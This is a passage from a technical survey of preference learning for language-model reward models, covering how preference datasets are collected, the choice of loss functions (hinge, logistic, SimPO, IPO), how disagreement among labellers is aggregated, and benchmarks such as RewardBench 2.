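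Scoring each answer only once also saves computing, like the shortcuts that Joachims and Burges had found for search results. For a ranking support vector machine, grouping the pairs would only save time, because the solution is the exact minimum over all the pairs regardless of the order in which the program processes them. But the order can affect the result when a large network is trained in a single pass over its data.

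Even when grouped, the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine answers are not independent evidence. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking provides at most 18.5 bits of information, about half the 36 bits that 36 separate comparisons could provide.

### Preference data in 2025 and 2026

Developers no longer rely on preferences for everything. In the November 2026 edition of the textbook, Lambert describes learning from preferences as one part of a longer process, alongside training on tasks such as maths, where a program can check the answer. Developers still need preference data for qualities that no program can check, such as whether a story is engaging.

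Developers have changed how they collect preference data several times. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recount in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that the first general collections came from volunteers and crowdworkers, with limited quality control. In 2023, the collections UltraFeedback and Nectar instead used the language model GPT-4 to label responses. Its labels were better than careless human ones, but a reward model trained on them inherits GPT-4's mistakes, including its tendency to favour its own answers.

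Wang and colleagues returned to using human annotators and hired specialists. Programming annotators, for example, needed work experience in software. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions compared answers to general, scientific, programming and multilingual requests. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero, or marked that neither answer was valid.

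The researchers then removed any pair for which even one person had chosen "neither". For each remaining pair, they kept the three closest judgements and removed the pair if these still differed by more than two points. Agreement on the 40,476 pairs left was very high, at 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the researchers acknowledge that this is partly due to the filtering.

The researchers averaged the three judgements and rounded to the nearest whole number. If two people slightly prefer one answer and the third slightly prefers the other, the average is a third of a point, which rounds to zero, so a two-to-one majority can count as a tie. The researchers published the tied pairs but did not train reward models on them.

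Other collections keep more of the disagreement or stay closer to real users:

- MultiPref, which *ResponseRank* (2025) uses, has two judgements from experts and two from crowdworkers for each of 10,461 pairs.
- In PRISM and Community Alignment, which *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) uses, the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. PRISM users rate every answer from 1 to 100. Community Alignment users pick the best of four, which gives three pairs and no order among the other answers.
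- Stanford Human Preferences has 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), one comment counts as preferred if it has a higher score than another that had been online for longer. As with Joachims's clicks, the preferred option has to win from the worse position.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest curated collection. The researchers gathered 40 million existing pairs and kept 26 million. In the first stage, people checked a small set of pairs, and the researchers tested a reward model on them. For each pair the model got wrong, a program found up to eight similar pairs, and language models labelled these after seeing related examples with human labels. Repeating this eight times produced about a million pairs.

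The second stage used no human labour. A pair could stay if its existing label agreed with the reward model, and language models decided most of the other cases. This method tends to keep labels that the reward model already predicts, including any that reflect a bias it shares with the original labels. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such biases are unavoidable.

In their experiments, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model. In a smaller test, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points over their unaided labels.

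But the human advantage depended on the guidance and tools annotators had. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, the gain was 0.4 points, which could be chance, since the sets of pairs in this test already differed by up to 0.6. Guidelines written by a language model for each pair raised the gain to 1.1. With search engines and AI assistants as well, it reached 3.2, so the best human labels were partly the work of AI. The researchers also didn't use the strongest reasoning models as labellers because of the cost, so the results may understate what AI labellers can do now.

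More recent work uses AI labellers to explain preferences as well as state them. For *RightDiff* (2026), a large language model compared the two answers in each pair, wrote criteria for judging them, applied the criteria and gave a verdict. The researchers discarded an analysis if its verdict contradicted the existing label or its quotations did not appear in the answers, which left about 109,000 pairs. Some of the labels required no one's judgement. For example, one source pairs working programs with copies that have had bugs inserted, and the correct version is recorded as the preferred one.

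### How this differs from an assistant's data

A reward model and the assistants of the 2000s both learn from preference pairs, but the pairs come from very different situations.

| | Assistants and search engines | Reward models for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Whose preferences | One user, or a small group such as the 20 or so users of Joachims's search engine | Dozens to thousands of people, often with AI labellers |
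| Stakes | The user attends the meeting or reads the page | A paid judgement of answers to someone else's request |
| Options | Meetings, routes or pages the user needed | Mostly samples from language models |
| Number of pairs | 9 from one choice in PTIME, 120 per driver in the route experiment | 64,832 for Reddit summaries, 26 million in the largest curated set |
| Description of an option | Named features, from seven criteria in PTIME to about 20,000 in Joachims's search engine | Raw text |
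| Ties | Rarely recorded | Recorded in some projects, but usually dropped before training |
| Skipped items | Hard to interpret | Explicitly marked, then dropped |

Someone who prefers short meetings on Monday and long ones on Tuesday has made a mistake, changed their mind or faced different circumstances. But when a dataset pools judgements from many people, two labellers who disagree may both be right about their own preferences. Collecting millions of pairs doesn't solve this, because each person contributes so few. HelpSteer3-Preference has roughly 20 to 30 judgements per annotator, far fewer than each driver supplied in the route experiment.

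Labellers never have to act on the answers they choose, unlike PTIME's users, who had to attend the meetings they picked. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that labellers may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. A labeller whose job depends on agreeing with the researchers also has a reason to guess what the researchers would choose. However, labellers have to consider both answers, whereas PTIME's users could take the first acceptable schedule.

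Sampling the options from a language model lets developers collect comparisons of exactly the kind of answer they want to improve. But both answers may be bad, and a comparison can't record that. Wang and colleagues' "neither" option can, but they discard this judgement when they remove the pair. An assistant that learned only from such data would learn which of two meetings a user dislikes less, but not that the user wants neither.

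Raw text removes the need to choose features in advance, which PTIME's developers had to do through interviews, but it also removes a safeguard. Fiechter and Rogers could forbid a negative weight on distance, while a reward model has no single weight for, say, length, so developers have to control such influences through the data. Stiennon and colleagues used only posts whose original summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens, to limit the effect of length. For the collection with inserted bugs, developers deleted comments that gave the errors away, so that a reward model would have to find the faulty code.

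### What people compare when they judge behaviour

All of these methods also assume something about how people arrive at a preference. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person adds up the rewards earned during each clip and tends to choose the larger total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. They call this shortfall regret. If chance plays no part in what happens, it is

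regret = V(start) − (rewards during the clip + V(end)),

where V is the largest total reward still available from a given position.

Suppose a delivery van is five steps from its destination and every step has a reward of −1, so V(start) is −5. In one clip the van drives two steps towards the destination, and in the other it drives two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so Christiano and colleagues' model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. But the van ends the first clip three steps from its destination and the second clip seven steps away. The clips' regrets are therefore 0 and 4, and with these values the logistic formula predicts that 98% of choices will favour the first clip.

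Knox and colleagues tested both models with a similar van on a grid of 100 squares. People learned the rules, with rewards expressed in dollars, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. They could also answer "same" or "can't tell", and the researchers treated these answers as Christiano and colleagues had. After removing participants who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

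Regret predicted these preferences better, with an average logistic loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choice people actually made. The improvement is modest, and most of the variation in people's choices remained unexplained. Both models led to nearly optimal driving with plenty of data, but the regret model did so more often with roughly 20 to 90 preferences.

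Total reward has another weakness when tasks can vary in length. If two clips are equally long, adding 2 to the reward for every step changes both totals equally, so comparing them can't reveal the error. But a penalty of 1 per step then becomes a gain of 1, and the van earns the most reward by never arriving. Regret avoids this because it depends on which behaviour is optimal. But it assumes people can recognise good behaviour, which gets harder as tasks become more complex. The participants also knew the true rewards, while a labeller comparing two essays has no list of rewards to work from.

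The two models make the same predictions for complete answers to a single prompt. Knox and colleagues show that they coincide when both clips start from the same position and finish the task, provided chance plays no part. Ouyang and colleagues treated each answer as a task that ends when the answer does. The models can differ when the conversation continues. A labeller may prefer a clarifying question that provides little help by itself because it could lead to a much better answer later. A reward model that attributes this preference to the question alone will give the question a high score without representing why it was useful.

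## Hinge loss, logistic loss and the return of target gaps

Ranking support vector machines use the hinge loss, while developers of language models mostly use the logistic loss. Some developers later added a target gap to the logistic loss, like the one in the hinge loss. Some researchers doubt that a reward model needs the probabilities that the logistic loss provides.

### After the order is right

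In the meeting example, treating "ignore" as a middle grade produced three preference pairs, and the ranking support vector machine's solution was w = (0.5, −0.5). Hinge loss and logistic loss respond differently when these weights double.

| Weights | Score gaps | Total hinge loss | Total logistic loss |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| (0.5, −0.5) | 1, 1, 2 | 0 | 0.753 |
| (1, −1) | 2, 2, 4 | 0 | 0.272 |
| (2, −2) | 4, 4, 8 | 0 | 0.037 |

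All three sets of weights rank every possible meeting in the same order. The hinge loss is zero for each, so the penalty on long vectors favors the first, which is the shortest. The logistic loss falls each time the weights double. If the data are separable, meaning some weights order every pair correctly, the logistic loss therefore has no minimum, and without a penalty the weights would grow for as long as training continued.

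When people disagree, the logistic loss has the advantage that its best score gap depends on the size of the majority, as in RankNet. The gap is 0.41 if 60% of people prefer A to B and 2.20 if 90% do, so a developer can turn it back into a probability. The average hinge loss is lowest at a gap of exactly 1 in both cases, so a developer can tell from the gap which option the majority prefers but not how large the majority is.

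### Gradient descent and the largest margin

On separable data, the two losses are more alike than the table suggests. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. They proved that with the logistic loss, the direction of the weights approaches that of the support vector machine's solution without slack, even though the training objective includes no margin and no penalty on long vectors.

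This happens because a pair with a large gap g contributes to the gradient in proportion to about exp(−g). As the weights grow, the pairs with the smallest gaps soon outweigh all the others, so each further step is almost entirely a combination of their difference vectors. A support vector machine's solution is also a combination of the difference vectors of the pairs with the smallest gaps.

The theorem requires separable data, a linear function without a constant, and a small enough fixed step size. It also requires a smooth loss that falls off exponentially, as the logistic loss does. It holds for any starting weights. Leaving out the constant is a restriction in ordinary classification, but not in ranking, where the constant cancels when one score is subtracted from another.

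The direction converges very slowly. After t steps, the loss is roughly proportional to 1/t, but the error in the direction is proportional to 1/log t, so halving that error requires squaring the number of steps.

The meeting example converges even more slowly. Starting from zero with a step size of 0.5, gradient descent puts all three pairs in the right order after one step. After 1,000 steps the total loss is about 0.001, but the weights are roughly (2.6, −4.5), so each extra hour offsets almost 1.8 points of relevance, compared with one point at the support vector machine's solution. The support vector machine ranks the new four-hour request above the ignored one, but gradient descent ranks it below until about step 200,000. The example is an exceptional case for the theorem because the pair of ignored and declined requests has a gap of exactly 1, yet removing that pair would not change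 the solution. Soudry and colleagues give a slower rate for such data and show that such data are rare.

Reward models are unlikely to get that far. Meta made only one pass over the data when it trained the reward models for its Llama 2 language models, because longer training caused overfitting. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 2.9 million comparisons, with 512 used for each update, so the pass would take only about 5,700 updates. Developers also usually train with variants of Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam separated the data without error but did not approach the largest margin.

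The other conditions are doubtful too. People's comparisons contradict each other, so a linear function of fixed features can't separate them. A large network might memorise the contradictions, but that would take many passes over the data. Its features also change during training, and the theorem applies to the last layer only after those features have settled and separate the data.

The result still matters in practice, because a model trained with the logistic loss can become more accurate while its loss on new data rises. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier for 4,000 passes over its training data. Between pass 50 and the end, its loss on new images rose from 0.52 to 1.18, while its error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The same can happen to a reward model. If it puts a new pair in the wrong order with a gap of −2, the logistic loss for that pair is 2.1. Doubling all the weights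 raises this loss to 4.0 without changing the order of any pair. A rising loss on new comparisons may therefore mean only that the model's probabilities are too close to 0 or 1, and developers who stop training at that point may give up some accuracy.

### The hinge loss in SLiC-HF

The hinge loss came back in a method that trains a language model directly on preference pairs. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, used the logarithm of the probability that a language model assigns to a summary as the summary's score. For a preferred summary y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, the loss is

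max(0, δ − log P(y⁺) + log P(y⁻)) − λ log P(y_ref).

The first part is the hinge loss with a target gap of δ, which the researchers set to 1. It becomes zero once the model assigns the preferred summary about 2.7 times the probability of the other. The second part keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour by rewarding high probability for a reference summary.

Zhao and colleagues used the comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. In the simplest version, they trained on these pairs directly. The loss fell as intended, but the summaries kept getting longer. Summaries from the version they selected averaged 41 words, up from 24 before training. They suspected this happened because other models had written the summaries in the data.

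A second version avoided this problem. The language model wrote eight summaries of each post, and another model, trained on the human comparisons, compared them in a knockout tournament whose seven matches provided seven new preference pairs. In a blind test, people preferred the resulting summaries to those of Stiennon and colleagues' reinforcement learning model 66% of the time, although the new model had about an eighth as many parameters. But its summaries were longer (37 words compared with 33), and when the researchers compared summaries of similar length, the two methods did about equally well. The two methods also used different language models and training algorithms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hinge loss.

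### Target gaps in Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta combined a target gap with the logistic loss. Its annotators had not only chosen between two answers but also marked how much better the chosen one was. To use this information, the developers changed the loss to

log(1 + exp(−(score gap − m))),

where the target gap m is larger for stronger preferences. *Llama 2* calls m a "margin", although it is a difference in scores rather than a distance from a boundary. Unlike the hinge loss, this loss doesn't stop at the target. At a gap of exactly m it is still 0.69, the same as the plain logistic loss for a tie.

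The developers tried two sets of targets for the four levels of preference. The small targets were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the large ones were 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table gives the share of new comparisons that each helpfulness reward model predicted correctly.

| How much better the chosen answer was | No target gap | Small targets | Large targets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
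| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All comparisons | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

Accuracy improved most clearly, by up to 1.6 percentage points, on pairs with a large difference in quality, which Meta considers the most important for improving its chatbot. Average accuracy rose by only half a point. Meta tested on 1,000 held-out comparisons from each of its 14 batches, so chance alone could shift an accuracy by nearly that much.

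As a side effect, the target gaps pushed the scores towards two extremes, more so when the targets were large. The developers warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes in the scores. The score gaps also no longer match the Bradley-Terry probabilities. If 75% of people prefer A to B and every choice has a target gap of 1, the loss is lowest at a score gap of about 1.8, which corresponds to 86% under the Bradley-Terry model.

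Meta removed the target gaps for its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes this to "diminishing improvements after data scaling". The theorem about gradient descent suggests a possible explanation. For a linear function and separable data, a fixed target gap does not affect the final direction of the weights, because the shifted loss also falls off exponentially. The gap can change only the path to that direction or, when pairs conflict, the compromise between them. However, a reward model is not linear, and Meta published no accuracy figures comparing models with and without the gaps.

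Meta still used the strength of preferences to select training data for Llama 3. Annotators marked each preference at one of four levels, and the developers trained only on pairs where the chosen answer was "better" or "significantly better". Annotators also edited some of the chosen answers to improve them, which gave those prompts three answers in a clear order: edited, chosen and rejected.

Lambert writes that using preference strength has not become standard, and that most developers reduce ratings to a plain choice. A fixed target gap needs no extra labels, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it a common extension of the standard loss.

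*Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) proposes setting the target gap for each pair according to the reward model's confidence, without asking people how strong their preference is. This avoids the need for expensive labels, and in the experiments it improved both the reward model's accuracy and results on later tasks. But confidence doesn't measure importance, as Whitfill and Slocum's example of the spelling error illustrates, so a large target gap could exaggerate a trivial difference. If the model is confident for the wrong reason, such as a preference for long answers, a larger target would reinforce the mistake.

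### SimPO and a family of losses

Target gaps also appeared in other methods that train a language model without a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation, applies the logistic loss to preference pairs. It scores an answer by how much more probable the answer has become since training began, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old.

In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) replaced this score with the average log-probability per token and added a fixed target gap to the logistic loss. The average matters because the total log-probability falls with every extra token. Suppose a 10-token answer has a total of −10 and a 40-token answer has a total of −30. SLiC-HF would score the short answer higher, but the averages are −1 and −0.75, so SimPO would score the long one higher. SimPO's target gap is therefore a difference in average log-probability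 per token, whereas SLiC-HF's is a difference in the total log-probability of whole answers.

Tang and colleagues (2024) put several such methods into one family in *Generalized Preference Optimization*. All of them calculate a score gap from the change in the two answers' probabilities, multiply it by a constant β and apply a convex function f. The choice of f determines the method:

- log(1 + exp(−gap)) gives direct preference optimisation.
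- max(0, 1 − gap) gives a version of SLiC.
- (1 − gap)² gives a method called IPO.

Unlike the other two losses, the squared loss penalises gaps well above the target of 1. At a gap of 3, the hinge loss is zero and the logistic loss is 0.05, but the squared loss is 4, so training pulls the gap back towards 1. This keeps the scores from growing without limit when the data are separable. Because the scores measure how far the language model has moved from its starting point, penalising large gaps also discourages it from moving too far.

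In controlled experiments, Tang and colleagues found that different losses in the family achieved similar trade-offs between performance and staying close to the original model, though each needed its own β. This suggests that when one loss beats another in a single experiment, the reason may be better tuning.

### If only the order matters

A more radical argument is that reward models don't need the Bradley-Terry model. In chess and in public contests between chatbots, each player takes part in many games. One chatbot contest had compared 130 language models in more than 1.7 million games, an average of over 26,000 per model. But in the data for a reward model, most answers appear in only one comparison. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that this is too little to estimate a separate strength for each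 answer. The Bradley-Terry model can still work because a network learns from features that answers share. They prove that, under certain conditions, the learned score gaps approach the true ones.

But they argue that developers don't need true score gaps. To pick the best of several answers, they only need scores that put the answers in the right order. The longer version of the paper, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024), describes estimating correct probabilities as potentially harder than predicting which answer wins.

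They therefore split up the pairs and train an ordinary classifier, with each preferred answer as a positive example and each rejected answer as a negative one. The classifier estimates how likely an answer is to win against a typical opponent, and the log odds of winning serve as the answer's score. In the meeting example, the ignored request would appear twice, as a positive example because it beat the declined request and as a negative example because it lost to the accepted one.

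This differs from the method of Herbrich and colleagues, who also turned ranking into classification but kept each pair together as a difference vector. Splitting the pairs lets developers use almost any classifier, including decision trees. It also discards which answer each one was compared with, so a good answer that lost to an excellent one counts as a negative example, just as a terrible answer does.

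Sun and colleagues tested the idea in more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two collections of prompts. They used an existing reward model in place of a human judge and made 5% to 38% of its labels wrong, with more errors on pairs of similar quality. Each new reward model then picked the answer it rated highest out of 500 for a prompt, and the existing model scored that answer. The classifiers generally picked better answers than the Bradley-Terry model, and their advantage was largest when many labels were wrong. The Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% were wrong.

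Human comparisons probably contain more errors than that, judging by how often Stiennon and colleagues' labellers disagreed. But evidence from real labels is less favourable to the classifier. Zhao and colleagues trained a similar model to call each summary "Good" or "Bad" and used the probability of "Good" as its score. It correctly predicted 71.3% of new human choices, compared with 73.2% for a model that read both summaries together. They describe both results as similar to the accuracy of Stiennon and colleagues' reward model, which was trained with the logistic loss on pairs.

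The simulated judge also made it possible to compare answers to different prompts, which improved the reward models substantially. Two answers by the same language model to the same prompt are often about equally good, so a judge can easily pick the wrong one. Answers to different prompts tend to vary more in quality. The longer version of the paper gives an example where answer quality follows a normal distribution. If a judge labels 67% of pairs correctly, doubling the spread of quality raises this to 78% without any improvement in the judge.

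Such comparisons could also determine the differences in zero point between prompts, which ordinary preference pairs cannot. But the experiments used a simulated judge that already had a single scale for all prompts, so they don't show that people can reliably decide whether a recipe is a better answer to one question than a poem is to another.

The argument about order applies when a reward model only selects answers. Meta used Llama 3's reward model this way, to choose the best of 10 to 30 answers to each prompt. In reinforcement learning, however, a language model learns to raise its average score, and averages depend on the distances between scores. Suppose one version of a chatbot always scores 2, while another scores 0 half the time and 3 the other half. The first has the higher average, 2 compared with 1.5. Squaring all the scores keeps the answers in the same order, but the averages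 become 4 and 4.5, so the second version now has the higher average.

Distances between scores matter in two other ways. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the language model moves away from its starting point, and the size of the scores determines how much that penalty counts. Some also use thresholds. For Llama 2, Meta replaced the helpfulness score with a separate safety model's score whenever the safety score was below 0.15. Changing the scores without changing their order could change which answers fall below this threshold.

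### What pooled choices add up to

There may also be no correct order, because people can want different things. A reward model then has to combine their preferences, and the loss determines how it does so.

Suppose 60% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. The Borda count, a voting rule, ranks each option by its average share of wins against the others. Here A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, so its average is 60%.

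| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count | Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

B ranks first, although 60% of people prefer A to B. The Bradley-Terry scores that best fit the choices produce the same order and imply that only 42% of people prefer A to B.

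Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the learned scores always rank options by total wins if every pair is equally likely to appear, there is unlimited data and the scores can take any values. At the minimum of the logistic loss, the number of wins the model predicts for each option equals the actual number, because otherwise raising or lowering that option's score would reduce the loss. Options with higher scores have more predicted wins, and therefore more actual wins.

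The order of two answers can depend on which other answers people compare. Without C, the Bradley-Terry model would put A ahead of B. Adding C, a poor answer that always loses to B, reverses the order. The hinge loss doesn't solve this problem, since in the example it is lowest when A and B tie at 0 and C scores −1. It penalizes any lead of B over C smaller than 1. Once B leads C by 1, moving A above B would also increase A's lead over C, which would raise the total loss.

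If the 40% of people who put A last dislike it intensely, B may be better for the group, since nobody puts B last. But the comparisons don't show how strongly people feel, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons.

The researchers' example is a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out a grant for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which slightly benefits the majority and may seriously harm the students who need the money. They also point out that, under the Borda count, people can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences.

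Disagreement can also come from the instructions. In one public dataset, some labellers were told to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, but the reward model is trained without information about which instruction applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested such models on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. A model trained on both kinds of comparison scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained only on comparisons about harm. They then trained a model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer, and judged answers by the low end of that range. This reduced the rate to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

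### The sign estimator

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, keep a single score for each answer and change the loss instead. They want to rank answers by average utility across all users, which the logistic loss distorts by giving less influence to people with strong preferences. They show that when difference vectors follow a normal distribution, each person's influence depends on the average of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the person chooses the first answer of a pair. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 for someone undecided and about 0.01 for someone 99% certain.

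The sign estimator selects the scores that put the fewest pairs in the wrong order. In the example with three answers, the order A, B, C contradicts 40% of the choices between A and B and 40% of those between A and C. The order B, A, C contradicts 60% and 40% of those choices, respectively, so the sign estimator puts A first.

For this to match the average utilities, every person who values an answer more than average by a certain amount must be balanced by an equally likely person who values it less by the same amount. Under this symmetry, people's choices split evenly between two answers with the same average utility, and an answer with a higher average wins more than half the time, so following the majority for each pair gives the correct order. To recover the weights of a linear function up to their scale, the method also needs enough variety in the pairs, including pairs of nearly identical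 answers.

Without symmetry, the method can fail badly. In an example from the paper, 70% of users gain 1 from an option and the rest lose a large amount, say 10, so the average utility is −2.3. Those who gain choose the option 73% of the time and the others almost never do, so it gets 51% of all choices. Aouad and colleagues use this example to show that the logistic loss can favour the wrong option, but the sign estimator would favour it too.

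Joachims had avoided minimising the number of wrongly ordered pairs because the problem is NP-hard. Aouad and colleagues tackle this problem by replacing the sudden jump in penalty between right and wrong orderings with a smooth curve, which they make steeper as training proceeds. Unlike the hinge and logistic losses, this curve limits the penalty for a single pair. However, the method needs a lot of data. Its guaranteed error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as many.

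The researchers tested the method on 200 simulated people. Each was based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions, and a language model estimated how likely that person was to prefer one chatbot answer to another. The researchers fitted a utility function to each simulated person's preferences and averaged these functions to obtain the true ranking. They did not force the preferences to be symmetric.

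With 200,000 comparisons, the weights learned with the logistic loss pointed 63° away from the true average, compared with 41° for the sign estimator. The logistic loss put about 12% of pairs in the wrong order, and the sign estimator about 8%. Exaggerating the differences between people increased the sign estimator's advantage. The sign estimator also did better than a method that sorted people into two, three or five groups and learned separate scores for each, even though that method used information about which choices came from the same person.

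An error of 41° is still large, and the test favoured a linear model because the researchers defined the true preferences with linear functions of the same features. The language model that simulated the people may also have made them more alike than real users are. On a typical question, two simulated people differed by only about 10 percentage points in how likely they were to prefer a given answer.

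## How well learned preferences carry over to new cases

A scoring function is useful only if it works for options nobody has compared. The easiest case is a new pair that resembles the training pairs, such as two more meeting requests from the same colleagues. A new kind of option, such as a first invitation to a conference abroad, is harder. The hardest options to score are those a program found by searching for high scores, because the search also finds options that the function scores too highly.

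### New pairs like the old ones

Herbrich and colleagues' bound covers new pairs drawn in the same way as the training pairs. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) distinguish predicting which option a person will prefer from recovering the weights of the person's utility function. They assume that the function is linear, every feature lies between 0 and 1, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1.

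If people answer without error, the number of pairs needed to predict their choices grows in proportion to the number of features, and halving the rate of wrong predictions takes about twice as many pairs. Prediction is harder when some answers are wrong. If all the available pairs are nearly tied, the answers are close to random, and no method can learn from a reasonable number of them. Ge and colleagues prove that prediction is still feasible if the options vary enough for near-ties to be uncommon.

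Recovering the weights can be impossible even with unlimited, error-free answers. If a route adviser is trained only on pairs in which one route is both faster and shorter, every driver picks that route, however they weigh time against distance. The adviser can predict choices in new pairs of this kind, but it can't learn how many extra kilometres a driver would accept to save ten minutes. It therefore has no basis for choosing between a fast, long route and a slow, short one.

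Random mistakes can help in learning people's preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, drivers pick the worse route more often when the gap between the two routes' scores is small, so their error rate indicates the size of the gap and, if the pairs are varied enough, the weights behind the scores. This works only if people err the way the model assumes.

Choosing which pairs to ask about solves the problem without that assumption. With two features, time and distance, the only unknown is time's share of the total weight. The adviser first offers two routes, one of which is better on time by exactly as much as it is worse on distance. If the driver picks that route, time has more than half the weight, and the adviser uses the next pair to test whether it has more than three quarters. Each answer halves the remaining range, so seven answers narrow it to less than 0.01. With m features, the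 number of questions grows roughly as m log(√m/ε), where ε is the permitted error in the weights.

If answers are unreliable, the method repeats each question and uses the majority answer. A nearly even split is also useful, because it means the true weights are close to the values the question tests. But the closer the search gets to those weights, the more repetitions it needs. If people choose the better option only 51% of the time, identifying it with 98% confidence takes about 10,000 answers. Wrong answers also slowed the similar halving strategy in ARNAULD, the interface tool from 2005.

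The method also has to produce options with the required features, whatever they are. A calendar program can easily propose an imaginary two-hour meeting, but it is much harder to write an essay that a neural network will represent as a particular list of numbers.

### What pretraining adds

The small neural network in the route experiment of 2000 predicted worse than a weighted sum, probably because it had only 120 pairs to learn from. Reward models have far more weights, but they start with useful features from pretraining.

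In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained different language models on the same comparisons to measure the effect of the starting model. In mathematics, reward models built on a version of Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters beat those built on Llama models with 70 billion. Qwen is itself strong at mathematics. The choice of preference data made no consistent difference in mathematics, but it did in other areas. One collection helped most with safety and with recognising answers that stay on topic, another helped most with factual accuracy, and a combination was best on average.

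Pretraining also gives a reward model features for length, formatting and tone. If labellers often prefer long, neatly formatted answers, the model can learn to score presentation instead of content. The benchmark RM-Bench tests for this. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes it as using answers with subtle differences in content and adding interference from length, formatting and style. In its hard pairs, the worse answer is presented more elaborately.

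*Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that a reward model with 9 billion parameters chose correctly in 87.6% of easy pairs but only 42.4% of hard ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the model must often have favored presentation over content. Debiasing raised its accuracy on hard pairs to 52.6% but lowered it on easy pairs to 82.0%, probably because presentation cues had helped on the easy ones.

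### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues wanted a benchmark whose prompts had not appeared in other tests. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased requests from real chatbot users. In five of the six areas, a reward model has to score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%. The final score is the average over the six areas. The table includes results for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest score in the researchers' comparison.

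| Area | What the reward model has to recognise | Prompts | Score of the top model |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Factuality | An answer without factual errors | 475 | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | An answer that obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 160 | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | The correct solution | 183 | 77.6 |
| Safety | When to help and when to refuse | 450 | 96.7 |
| Focus | An answer to the question the user asked | 495 | 98.4 |
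| Ties | Several equally good answers | 102 | 81.2 |
| Average | | | 84.1 |

Each question in the last area has several correct answers, such as a request to name one of the seven colours of the rainbow. A reward model must score every correct answer above every wrong one. It also gets credit if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the differences among the correct ones. Otherwise, training could push a language model harder towards always saying "blue" than towards avoiding "brown".

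The top model, which has 8 billion parameters, learned from the collection of 26 million curated pairs and beat reward models almost nine times its size. In a comparison in *Skill-RM* (June 2026), its score of 84.1 was still the highest among reward models that output a number directly. A system that judged answers with written criteria reached 82.3. In the original test, the general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 79.5 as a judge but scored 89.8 in mathematics, so the model with the highest average isn't necessarily the best judge for every task.

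A good score on short answers also may not carry over to other formats. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on long research reports. One older model, built on Mistral 7B, picked the better of two reports 60.5% of the time. It put four reports in the right order 24% of the time, compared with 4% for guessing. Its learned preferences partly applied to reports, but were far from reliable enough to replace a careful reader.

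### Scores implied by direct preference optimisation

A language model trained with direct preference optimisation implies a score for any answer, based on how much more probable training has made that answer, even though the method needs no separate reward model.

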